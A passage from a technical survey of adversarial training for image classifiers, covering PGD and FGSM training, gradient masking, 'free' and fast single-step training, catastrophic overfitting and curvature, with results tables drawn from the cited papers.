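Once PGD has found a perturbation, the training software computes the weight gradient as if the perturbation were fixed, although a change in the weights would also change the attack. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this is legitimate. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) and φ(θ) for its maximum over the ball. If exactly one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, and g changes smoothly with the weights, then

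∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

When the weights change slightly, the worst perturbation may shift slightly too. A small permitted shift away from a maximum barely changes the loss, so it doesn't contribute to the weight gradient. This reasoning holds only if the attack finds a perturbation at or near the maximum. If the attack stops well short of it, the gradient is for the loss at a different point, and lowering the loss there may not lower the maximum. This happens with FGSM when the network has learned weights that make FGSM's perturbations weak.

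Two assumptions fail for these networks. The loss isn't smooth everywhere, because rectified linear units and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch) put kinks in it. PGD also finds local maxima, not the global one. Mądry and colleagues argued that neither problem matters much. The kinks take up no volume, so training almost never lands exactly on one. A local maximum is also the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update at least lowers the worst-case loss for an attacker confined to that region. This second argument doesn't apply to FGSM, which doesn't generally reach even a local maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) noted that PGD training works in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in it.

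A further problem is that when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, moving the weights against the gradient at one of them can raise the maximum. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary from the theorem saying that such a step lowers the maximum, but Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. As an invented example with two weights, suppose two perturbations have the same loss, with weight gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3). A step of size η against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 10η but raises the second by 8η, so the maximum goes up, however small η is. A step along (−1, 0) would have lowered both.

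Exact ties are presumably rare, but the 100,000 restarts found many near-ties, so the concern is realistic. Latorre and colleagues designed an update that accounts for tied perturbations, and it increased robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization. Ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with rectified linear units and batch normalization, which most people use, and they wrote that current theory can't explain why. The evidence that PGD training works is therefore mainly empirical. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout training.

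### Ordinary, FGSM and PGD training compared

Mądry and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes in three ways: on clean images, FGSM images and PGD images. For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network, which has shortcut connections around its layers, and a version with layers ten times as wide. The table gives test accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
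|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is label leaking. They had no robustness to PGD, and under seven-step PGD they did slightly worse than networks with no defense. Adding a small random step before FGSM didn't reveal this weakness, since the networks still had 90.4% and 95.0% accuracy. The same step had more than doubled the error of the ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

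FGSM images made with another network's gradients did expose the masking. The wide FGSM-trained network classified 92.2% of these images correctly when they came from another network trained the same way, but only 53.7% when they came from an ordinary wide network. The same reversal had revealed masking on ImageNet.

Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, which the network can overfit. PGD takes repeated steps and also produces more varied perturbations, so they couldn't tell from their comparison which difference mattered. A 2020 experiment addressed that question. They limited their claim to large ε. At small ε, they wrote, the loss is often linear enough around the clean image that FGSM and PGD produce similar perturbations, in which case FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on. The linear explanation therefore seems to hold over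 short distances, and whether single-step training works depends on how short they are.

The last rows of the table fit poorly with the view that too much linearity causes adversarial examples. Increasing the attack from one step to 20 lowered the ordinary wide network's accuracy by another 29 percentage points, but the PGD-trained network's by only 10. The one-step attack was therefore closer in effect to the 20-step attack on the PGD-trained network, as one would expect if PGD training had made the loss more linear inside the ball.

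Network size also mattered, because a network that withstands attacks has to separate whole cubes around the images instead of single points, which makes the boundary between classes more complicated. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny convolutional network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling it. Small networks that could learn the digits well from clean images gave every image the same label under PGD training. On CIFAR-10, even the simple network was large enough to become robust. Widening it raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points under 20-step PGD, but by nearly 8 on clean images.

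### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The final MNIST network had 98.8% clean accuracy and 93.2% under the 40-step attack used in training. The most damaging attack tested, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, reduced this to 89.3%. The wide CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, which the paper called significant but "still far from satisfactory". Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples made with an independently trained copy and 86.0% on those made with an ordinary network. These transfer attacks were weaker than the white-box attack, as expected when a network's own gradients are useful for attacking it.

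The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer had any effect, and each of these had a single nonzero weight. The layer therefore made three copies of the image and, in each, set every pixel below some threshold to zero. A perturbation that left a pixel below the threshold had no effect. Mądry and colleagues tried building this and the network's other defenses by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Tramèr and colleagues had more success rounding pixels to black or white. The network's robustness on MNIST therefore depends a good deal on the images being nearly black and white, and the CIFAR-10 figure is a better guide to how well the method works in general.

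Mądry and colleagues also criticized earlier tests that used only FGSM. Shaham and colleagues, for example, had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the range can turn every image into the same uniform gray, and no classifier can get 70% of those right.

### How many steps are necessary?

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, tested whether training needs all seven steps. On CIFAR-10, they compared standard seven-step training with training that uses two steps of 8/255, which takes well under half the computation. Under a 100-step attack, the network trained with seven steps had 47.2% accuracy and the one trained with two had 46.2%.

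They then reduced the number of steps to one and used three kinds of attack, each with and without a random start anywhere in the ball. The first was FGSM. The other two moved the input toward a wrong class, either the one with the lowest predicted probability or the one with the highest, called the "most confusing" class.

| Single-step attack used in training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
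| FGSM | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least likely class | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class, random start | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing class | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Most confusing class, random start | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

With a random start, Wang and Zhang's single-step training came close to seven-step training. Their FGSM-trained network had 42.9% accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 47.6% for their seven-step network. Tramèr and colleagues had much less success with a random start on MNIST. This may be partly because their gradient step used only half the budget, while Wang and Zhang took a gradient step of the full ε and clipped the result, but the datasets and budgets also differed.

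But label leaking and gradient masking came back when Wang and Zhang trained with budgets of 12/255 or 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

Wang and Zhang also measured the average squared length of the input gradient over the CIFAR-10 test images. It was 395.0 for an ordinary network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one, whereas single-step training on ImageNet had made the average gradient larger. They proposed that a small gradient makes a network robust. But gradient masking can also produce small gradients, as in defensive distillation, so a small gradient is good evidence of robustness only if the network also withstands strong attacks.

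### Why had it failed on ImageNet?

Multi-step training worked on CIFAR-10 in 2017, but it hadn't worked for Kurakin and colleagues a year earlier. Several differences may explain this. Their images were larger and came from 1,000 classes, their perturbation budget went up to 16/255 instead of 8/255, their attack always started from the clean image, and half of every batch was clean. They suspected that their network was too small.

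The first retry suggests that the lack of random starts wasn't the main problem. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained the same type of network, Inception v3, on PGD examples with random starts, using 53 graphics processors for about six days. Like the 2016 team, they mixed clean and attacked images, because they found this worked better than the pure min-max version. The network had 3.9% accuracy under the worst of several attacks that steered the image toward a chosen wrong class, at up to 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the single-step network from 2016.

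They appeared to do much better with "logit pairing", which penalizes the difference between the network's raw output scores for a clean image and for its attacked version. Accuracy rose to 27.9%, but their attacks took at most ten steps. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, retrained such a network with similar settings and measured 38.1% accuracy under a ten-step attack and 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack. They also cite an independent evaluation that found 0% accuracy for the original network. The retrained network, which was trained on ten-step attacks, had mostly learned to resist attacks of that length, so training on a multi-step attack does not rule out misleading gradients.

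To find the cause, Xie and Yuille then trained ResNet-152, a residual network with 152 layers, at ε = 16/255 and tested it with 2,000-step attacks toward randomly chosen classes. They varied the number of attack steps in training and whether they included clean images. A third version included clean images but used separate batch normalization for them, so that the network computed separate averages for clean and attacked images.

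| Attack steps in training | Attacked images only | Equal mix | Equal mix, separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | about 0% | 31.2% |

Removing the clean images nearly doubled robust accuracy when training used 30 attack steps. With five steps, training produced some robustness only when the clean images were removed. Ten steps with an equal mix of clean and adversarial images gave 3.2% robust accuracy, close to Kannan and colleagues' 3.9%, though the networks and tests were different.

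The third version shows that the clean images themselves do little harm. Attacked images produced larger averages and a larger spread inside the network than clean ones did, so batch normalization with one set of statistics for both suited neither. Kurakin and colleagues had mixed the two kinds of image to make batch normalization work. Replacing batch normalization with group normalization, which treats each image separately, also solved the problem and gave 39.0% with an equal mix of clean and attacked images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, later took batch normalization out of a smaller ImageNet network. Its accuracy under PGD rose from 13.57% to 23.56%, and its clean accuracy from 59.28% to 74.06%.

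The perturbation budget also mattered. Xie and Yuille found that mixing clean and adversarial images in a batch caused no problems at ε = 8/255, even on ImageNet, and Kannan and colleagues had no trouble with mixed batches on MNIST. When the perturbations are small or the images are simple, clean and adversarial images are presumably similar enough to share one set of batch normalization statistics.

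Kurakin and colleagues were partly right to suspect that network size mattered, but it mattered less than they had thought. Going from 152 layers to 338 added 2.4 percentage points of robust accuracy, compared with 0.5 points of clean accuracy in ordinary training, and robustness kept improving up to 638 layers. These gains are useful but small compared with the effect of the clean images.

The most likely explanation for the 2016 failure is therefore the combination of mixed batches, batch normalization and a perturbation budget of 16/255. This is still a conjecture, because none of these teams reran the 2016 recipe with one change at a time. With an equal mix of clean and attacked images and 20 attack steps, Xie and Yuille still got 13.6% accuracy under attack, so mixing alone may not explain why the 2016 network had no robustness at all. The 2016 recipe also gave attacked images little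 weight in the loss and used mostly small perturbations. Xie and Yuille started 80% of their attacks from a random point and the rest from the clean image. None of the teams trained only on attacked images while starting every attack from the clean image, so it is unknown how much the random start contributes on ImageNet.

Wang and Zhang also tried ImageNet at 16/255. One step again led to severe label leaking and gradient masking, even with a random start and the most confusing class as the target. Two steps of 8/255 worked, provided they also softened the training labels by moving some probability to wrong classes. Training a 50-layer network took about two days on eight graphics processors, while a rival team had used 128. Their 152-layer network had 46.5% accuracy under ten-step attacks toward random classes but 26.6% under 100 steps. The rival network, trained with 30 steps, fell from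 52.5% to 41.7%. The steeper drop in Wang and Zhang's network suggests that training with two steps left more gradient masking. Under attacks that could aim for any wrong class, both networks had about 7% accuracy, so neither was practically robust at this budget.

### The defense that held up

In early 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine defenses that had just been accepted at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), seven of the nine did not work. Athalye and his coauthors called the common flaw "obfuscated gradients", meaning that the defense itself makes the gradient useless to an attacker. Some defenses contained an operation with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. Others transformed the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient changed every time,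 or ran the image through so many successive computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

Each flaw had a fairly simple remedy. For JPEG compression, the attacker applies the real compression in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if it left the image unchanged, which is nearly true. For random transformations, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them. Under attack, six of the defenses had accuracies between 0% and 9%, and a seventh, on MNIST, kept 55%.

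PGD training kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about what its creators had measured. The cascade training of Na and colleagues kept 15% at roughly 4/255, although its creators had reported up to 42.5% under the basic iterative method. Kannan and colleagues scaled up PGD training because Athalye and his coauthors had endorsed it as the only one of these defenses they couldn't break. Their failure to break it is stronger support than any of the original experiments, because they were experts who had tried to break the method and had broken most of its competitors.

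Multi-step training also produced better attacks on other networks. Kannan and colleagues computed iterative examples on their logit-pairing network and used them against an ensemble-trained Inception v3, whose accuracy under transfer attacks fell from 66.6% to 47.1%. They thought the examples were so effective because the logit-pairing network had been trained on multi-step attacks. The transfer attacks in the original tests had come from networks with at most one or two steps of adversarial training.

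### Limits, and where the method stands now

The main drawback of multi-step training is the amount of computation it needs. The seven-step CIFAR-10 recipe takes about eight times as much as ordinary training. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that this is a minimum, because the harder task may also require more passes through the data and a larger network. Once trained, the network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

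Another limit is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines on test images late in training while it continues to improve on the training images. Unlike the sudden collapse in single-step training, this decline is gradual, and the network stays partly robust. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) list it among the method's failings, along with robustness they consider insufficient. They look for the cause in the formulation, where attacker and defender both optimize a smooth substitute for the number of errors.

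Researchers nevertheless still measure new methods against PGD training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty variants of adversarial training under the same conditions, without extra data. On CIFAR-10 at its usual budget, a plain PGD-trained network with 18 layers had 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 44.04% of the much wider network from 2017. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights as the final network, raised the 18-layer network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.49%, the highest in the comparison, but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%.

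| Dataset | PGD training | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.33% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 21.44% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 17.04% | 19.77% |

Weight averaging may help partly by reducing robust overfitting. Avoiding the late decline in robustness can't explain the whole gain, because Pan and Yao already kept the version of each network that did best under attack on held-out images. Plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 took 6,954 seconds, about three and a half times as long as FGSM training. Several repaired single-step methods came within about half a percentage point of the 50.49% in less than half the time PGD training took.

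## 2019 to 2020: random starts and the discovery of catastrophic overfitting

By 2019 multi-step training worked, but every attack step added another gradient computation to each weight update, and few research groups had enough computing power for it. Seven-step training of the wide CIFAR-10 network took about four days on one graphics processor. Using fewer steps was the obvious way to shorten training, but Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) warned in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that networks trained on weak attacks could fail against strong ones.

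### Two gradients from one backward pass

Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back through the layers toward the input. A single backward pass can therefore deliver both the weight gradient and the input gradient, but PGD training uses only one of them each time. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used both. For each batch of images, their algorithm repeats the following m times:

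compute ∇_θ L and ∇ₓL together, at x + δ

θ ← θ − τ·∇_θ L

δ ← clip( δ + ε·sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε )

Here τ is the learning rate, and clip keeps every entry of δ between −ε and ε. The attack takes full FGSM steps of size ε, with a weight update between steps. The algorithm stays on each batch for m rounds, so each image gets m attack steps. It makes only 1/m as many passes through the data, which keeps the total computation the same as in ordinary training. When a new batch arrives, δ keeps its last value, even though it was computed for different images.

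When Shafahi and colleagues trained ordinary networks on repeated batches, without an attack, accuracy dropped slightly for small m and drastically for large m. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, under a 20-step PGD attack with 10 random restarts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| "Free", m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 |
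| "Free", m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| "Free", m = 10 | 83.94% | 45.94% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, "free" training produced models as robust as those from seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network trained in under 50 hours on four graphics processors and had 43.4% accuracy under a 50-step attack at ε = 2/255. At ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, "free" training reached 31.9% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 36.4% for two-step PGD training, which took about three and a half times as long.

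The method is still in use, for example by Awad and colleagues in 2025 and as a baseline in *SORA* (2026).

### A random start and one full step

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, noticed that "free" training closely resembles the FGSM training that researchers had given up on. Both take full steps of size ε, yet only "free" training gave networks that withstood PGD. One difference is that FGSM computes its gradient at the clean image, whereas "free" training computes it at an image that already carries a perturbation left over from an earlier step. Since a perturbation made for other images is unlikely to be a good starting point, Wong and colleagues guessed that any nonzero start would do.

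Their algorithm processes each batch once, in four lines:

δ = random, with each entry drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

δ ← δ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y))

δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)

θ ← θ − τ·∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

The first line picks a random point anywhere in the ball. The second computes one input gradient there and moves every pixel by the step size α. If a pixel has moved past the limit, the third line sets it to the limit. The fourth updates the weights on the resulting image.

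The step size α determines where the pixels end up. Suppose ε is 8 levels, α is 10, and the gradient's sign is positive. A pixel that starts at +3 moves to +13 and is clipped to the limit of +8. One that starts at −5 ends at +5, inside the ball. On average, 62.5% of pixels end at the limit, and the rest end between 2 and 8 levels from their original values. With α = 16, even a pixel that starts at −8 reaches +8, so every pixel ends at the limit and the attack always lands on a corner of the ball, as plain FGSM does.

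Like other single-step training, the new method takes about twice as much computation per epoch (one pass through the training images) as ordinary training, because computing the perturbation and updating the weights each require a separate backward pass. An epoch of "free" training takes about half as long, at 13 seconds compared with 25 on CIFAR-10, but it took 80 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy, compared with 15 for the new method.

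Wong and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train networks as quickly as possible. A cyclic learning rate rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, which lets a network finish training in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the computation with 16-bit numbers, which newer graphics processors handle faster.

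### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network in several ways at ε = 8/255 to isolate the effect of the starting point. They attacked each version using 50-step PGD with 10 random restarts, and averaged the results over three runs. They used the DAWNBench techniques for every model in the table.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
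| FGSM, zero start, α = 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |
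| "Free", m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Changing only the starting point raised robust accuracy from 0.00% to 44.01%. Starting from the leftover perturbation worked nearly as well as starting from a random one, which supports the guess that the start mainly has to be nonzero. Wang and Zhang had already obtained similar robustness in 2018 with a random start over the whole ball, but they presented it as a diagnostic experiment for a more elaborate method. Wong and colleagues proposed using it as the training method.

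Wong and colleagues wrote that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training, but with the same network and the same speedups, PGD training reached 50.69% robust accuracy and FGSM training 46.06%. The FGSM figure is close to the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training in 2017, but that result was for a different network under a weaker attack. Li, Jana and colleagues made the same objection in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), noting that better learning-rate schedules and early stopping had improved PGD training a good deal since 2017.

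The best-known result was that the new method trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes. On the same hardware, the original "free" recipe took about 11 hours and the original PGD recipe about 83 hours. Most of the speedup came from the DAWNBench techniques and the smaller network. With both, PGD training also reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, and replacing PGD with a single step sped up training by a further factor of less than three.

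Because FGSM-trained networks had often looked robust without being so, Wong and colleagues also checked their method without relying on an attack. They trained two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, one with FGSM from a random start and one with 40-step PGD. They then used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimization method, to count the test digits on which no permitted perturbation could fool each network. At ε = 0.1, the FGSM-trained network was provably robust on 96.8% of digits and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%. Gradient masking can't explain this, because the method doesn't follow gradients. The computation was too large at ε = 0.3 and for networks trained on anything harder than MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 figures still depend on PGD attacks.

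On ImageNet, training took 12 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 52 for "free" training. Robust accuracy was 43.43% at ε = 2/255 and 30.18% at 4/255, close to the 43.28% and 31.08% of "free" training, but clean accuracy was three to five points lower. These results don't show much about the random start, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion later trained ImageNet networks with plain FGSM at both budgets, and those networks didn't collapse either (*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, 2020).

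### Why the 2017 random start had failed

The 2017 attack by Tramèr and colleagues shifted each pixel randomly by exactly ±ε/2 and then took a gradient step of ε/2, so the total change was −ε, 0 or +ε. In the new version, the random shift can be anything between −ε and ε, and the gradient step is at least ε.

Wong and colleagues tested each change separately on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with ten runs per version.

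| Start | Step size | PGD accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly ±ε/2 (2017) | ε/2 (2017) | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| Exactly ±ε/2 | ε | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform from −ε to ε | ε/2 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Uniform from −ε to ε | ε | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The uniform start accounted for most of the improvement, and a full step helped only when combined with it. The standard deviation of 36 points around a mean of 35% in the first row implies that some runs of the 2017 method ended with considerable robustness and others with almost none. The 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues measured was therefore well within the method's normal range, and another run might have looked much more promising.

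### A sudden collapse during training

Wong and colleagues measured the network's accuracy under PGD throughout plain FGSM training. The network first became reasonably robust, but then its accuracy under PGD fell to 0% within a couple of epochs, which explains the zeros in the CIFAR-10 table. They named this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

"Overfitting" usually means that a model does well on its training images and worse on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to the single-step attack used in training, so it fails against PGD attacks even on its own training images.

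The training loss doesn't rise during the collapse, because it is computed only on FGSM images, which the network gets better at classifying. In a 30-epoch run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Earlier researchers, including Mądry and colleagues, had generally tested networks against multi-step attacks only after training had finished. A result of 0% robust accuracy at that point could not show whether the network had never been robust or had lost its robustness during training, so it was natural to conclude that FGSM was too weak an attack to train on. The new observation makes that conclusion doubtful, since training with FGSM had produced a fairly robust network before the collapse.

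Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, described much the same pattern a month later. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and compared its average loss under FGSM and PGD. The two losses were nearly equal after 4,000 updates and far apart after 60,000. To find when the change began, they measured how differently the network responded to FGSM images and to images from an iterative attack. The difference was small at first and started to grow after about 8,000 updates.

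Even tests at the end of every epoch can miss a collapse. Li and colleagues checked accuracy under PGD every ten batches during the last five epochs of a run with the recommended random start. The run looked successful when measured once per epoch, but its robust accuracy had plunged and recovered within a few batches. They concluded that the random start helps the network recover from collapses more than it prevents them, because it gives the attack a chance of finding harmful perturbations again. As evidence, they trained a network using plain FGSM with no random start, but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped. The network collapsed several times, recovered each time, and ended up robust.

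### Stopping before the collapse

The collapse is abrupt, which makes it easy to detect. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of 128 training images. If accuracy had suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the network from before the drop. The check adds about five gradient computations to an epoch that needs nearly 800.

Early stopping gave plain FGSM training 38.86% robust accuracy instead of 0.00%. It also kept the version with a random start and a step size of 16/255 from failing, and that version reached 40.38%. But clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases, 14 to 15 percentage points lower than after a full run. The learning-rate schedule probably explains much of this gap. Judging by the training times, the plain FGSM runs stopped about two thirds of the way through, while the learning rate was still high and before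 the long stretch of small updates in which accuracy usually improves. Early stopping therefore gives a usable network, but a random start with a suitable step size gives higher clean and robust accuracy without it.

### How reliable was the random start?

The step size α had to be chosen carefully. Wong and colleagues tried values from 1/255 to 16/255. Robust accuracy rose until α reached 10/255 but was zero above 11/255, so the recommended setting was very close to the point of collapse. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) objected that the method works only with specific step sizes and is sensitive to the network's architecture.

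Long training was another risk. *Fast adversarial training using FGSM*, the notes that accompany Wong, Rice and Kolter's code, lists many epochs of training and fine-tuning with very small learning rates among the causes of failure. Li and colleagues ran the random-start method 25 times with a standard PGD training schedule, in which the learning rate drops after epochs 50 and 75 of 100. Every run collapsed by epoch 70. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly found that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. The 30-epoch cyclic schedule therefore saved time and also usually ended training before the collapse. Even then, one of the runs Li and colleagues examined collapsed for good around epoch 26.

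Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the new recipe also failed at larger perturbation budgets, starting at 10/255 on CIFAR-10. Wang and Zhang had earlier had trouble with larger budgets.

### Overfitting to a restricted set of perturbations?

Wong and colleagues suspected that the collapse came from a lack of variety in the training attack. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, and so does the random-start version with a step size of 2ε. The 2017 version can also leave a pixel unchanged. None of these attacks produces intermediate changes, so a network trained on them could learn to be robust only at those few values. On this view, the uniform start works because it spreads the training examples over the whole ball.

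They had some direct evidence. PGD attacks on a robust network changed most pixels by close to the limit, while attacks on a collapsed network produced more changes between zero and the limit. The collapsed network was evidently vulnerable to these intermediate changes, which its training had skipped.

This evidence shows where the weakness is but doesn't establish that lack of variety caused it, and "free" training counts against that explanation. Its perturbation starts at zero and changes by exactly ε at each step, with clipping at the limits. Except at pixels close to black or white, every entry of δ is therefore −ε, 0 or +ε, the same three values as in the 2017 method, yet "free" training produced robust networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion soon refuted the explanation more directly. They pushed PGD's perturbations to the corners of the ball during training, and the network became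 just as robust as with ordinary PGD.

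## 2020: local linearity as the explanation of the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran this test on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using ten-step PGD. Over five runs, training only on the corners of the ball gave an average of 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training and 0.00% after FGSM training. Their PGD also started from the clean image instead of a random point, so each image had only one training perturbation for any given weights. PGD training therefore doesn't depend on randomness or on pixel changes smaller than ε. The remaining difference is that PGD computes ten gradients to choose a corner, while FGSM computes one.

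A single gradient is enough to approximate the worst perturbation if the loss is close to linear inside the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that FGSM training collapses when the network stops being linear in this sense. This doesn't contradict the 2014 explanation that too much linearity causes adversarial examples, because the two claims are about different properties of the loss.

### Steepness and curvature

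One property is how steep the loss is at an image. The other is how much its gradient changes nearby. With g for the input gradient at x, the loss at a perturbed image is

L(θ, x + δ, y) = L(θ, x, y) + g·δ + error(δ)

Steepness determines the term g·δ, which can reach ε‖g‖₁ within the budget. The error term is zero everywhere in the ball if the gradient is constant there. Qin and colleagues measured departures from linearity by the largest error in the ball:

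γ = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) − g·δ|

The loss in the ball can therefore never exceed L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ.

When γ is zero, FGSM solves the inner maximization exactly, because g·δ is then the only thing that varies and FGSM makes it as large as the budget allows. (A weaker condition is enough. If no entry of the gradient changes sign inside the ball, the loss rises all the way to the FGSM corner, even if it doesn't rise at a constant rate.)

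A perfectly linear loss can be very steep, which is the danger Goodfellow and colleagues described, or almost flat, in which case the network is robust. In the earlier one-pixel example of gradient masking, where the loss was 1 + 0.1t − t³, the steepness term was only 0.1 but γ was 1.

So a defense should reduce the steepness without increasing γ, and a low loss on FGSM images doesn't guarantee that.

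### Robust networks are less curved

Before catastrophic overfitting had a name, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) studied how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They took an ordinary 18-layer residual network and trained it for 20 more epochs on DeepFool images from CIFAR-10. They then estimated the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image, which is the table of the loss's second derivatives. Its 3,072 eigenvalues give the curvature in 3,072 perpendicular directions.

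They estimated the curvature by comparing gradients a small distance apart. Exact second derivatives would have missed most of it, because rectified linear units make a network's scores piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of the scores are zero except at the kinks. The extra training sharply reduced the curvature over 100 test images. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
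|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After training on DeepFool images | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On the robust network, FGSM did almost as much damage as 20-step PGD. On the ordinary network, 20-step PGD removed nearly all of the accuracy that remained under FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called this somewhat paradoxical, because the robust network is harder to fool, yet a simple attack can find most of its weaknesses.

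They also worked out how curvature affects the distance to the nearest adversarial example, treating the loss as quadratic. In the simplest case, the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature ν, and an attacker needs to raise the loss by c. The necessary distance r (an ℓ2 length) satisfies

‖g‖r + νr²/2 = c

If ‖g‖ and c are both 1, then r is 1 when the loss is linear and 0.5 when ν is 4. At the same steepness, the more curved loss lets the attacker succeed with a perturbation half as large. Real networks come fairly close to this case, in which the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

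Lower curvature might still have been a side effect of robustness. To check, they trained on clean images only and added a penalty on curvature, a method they called CURE:

‖∇ₓL(θ, x + hz, y) − ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖²

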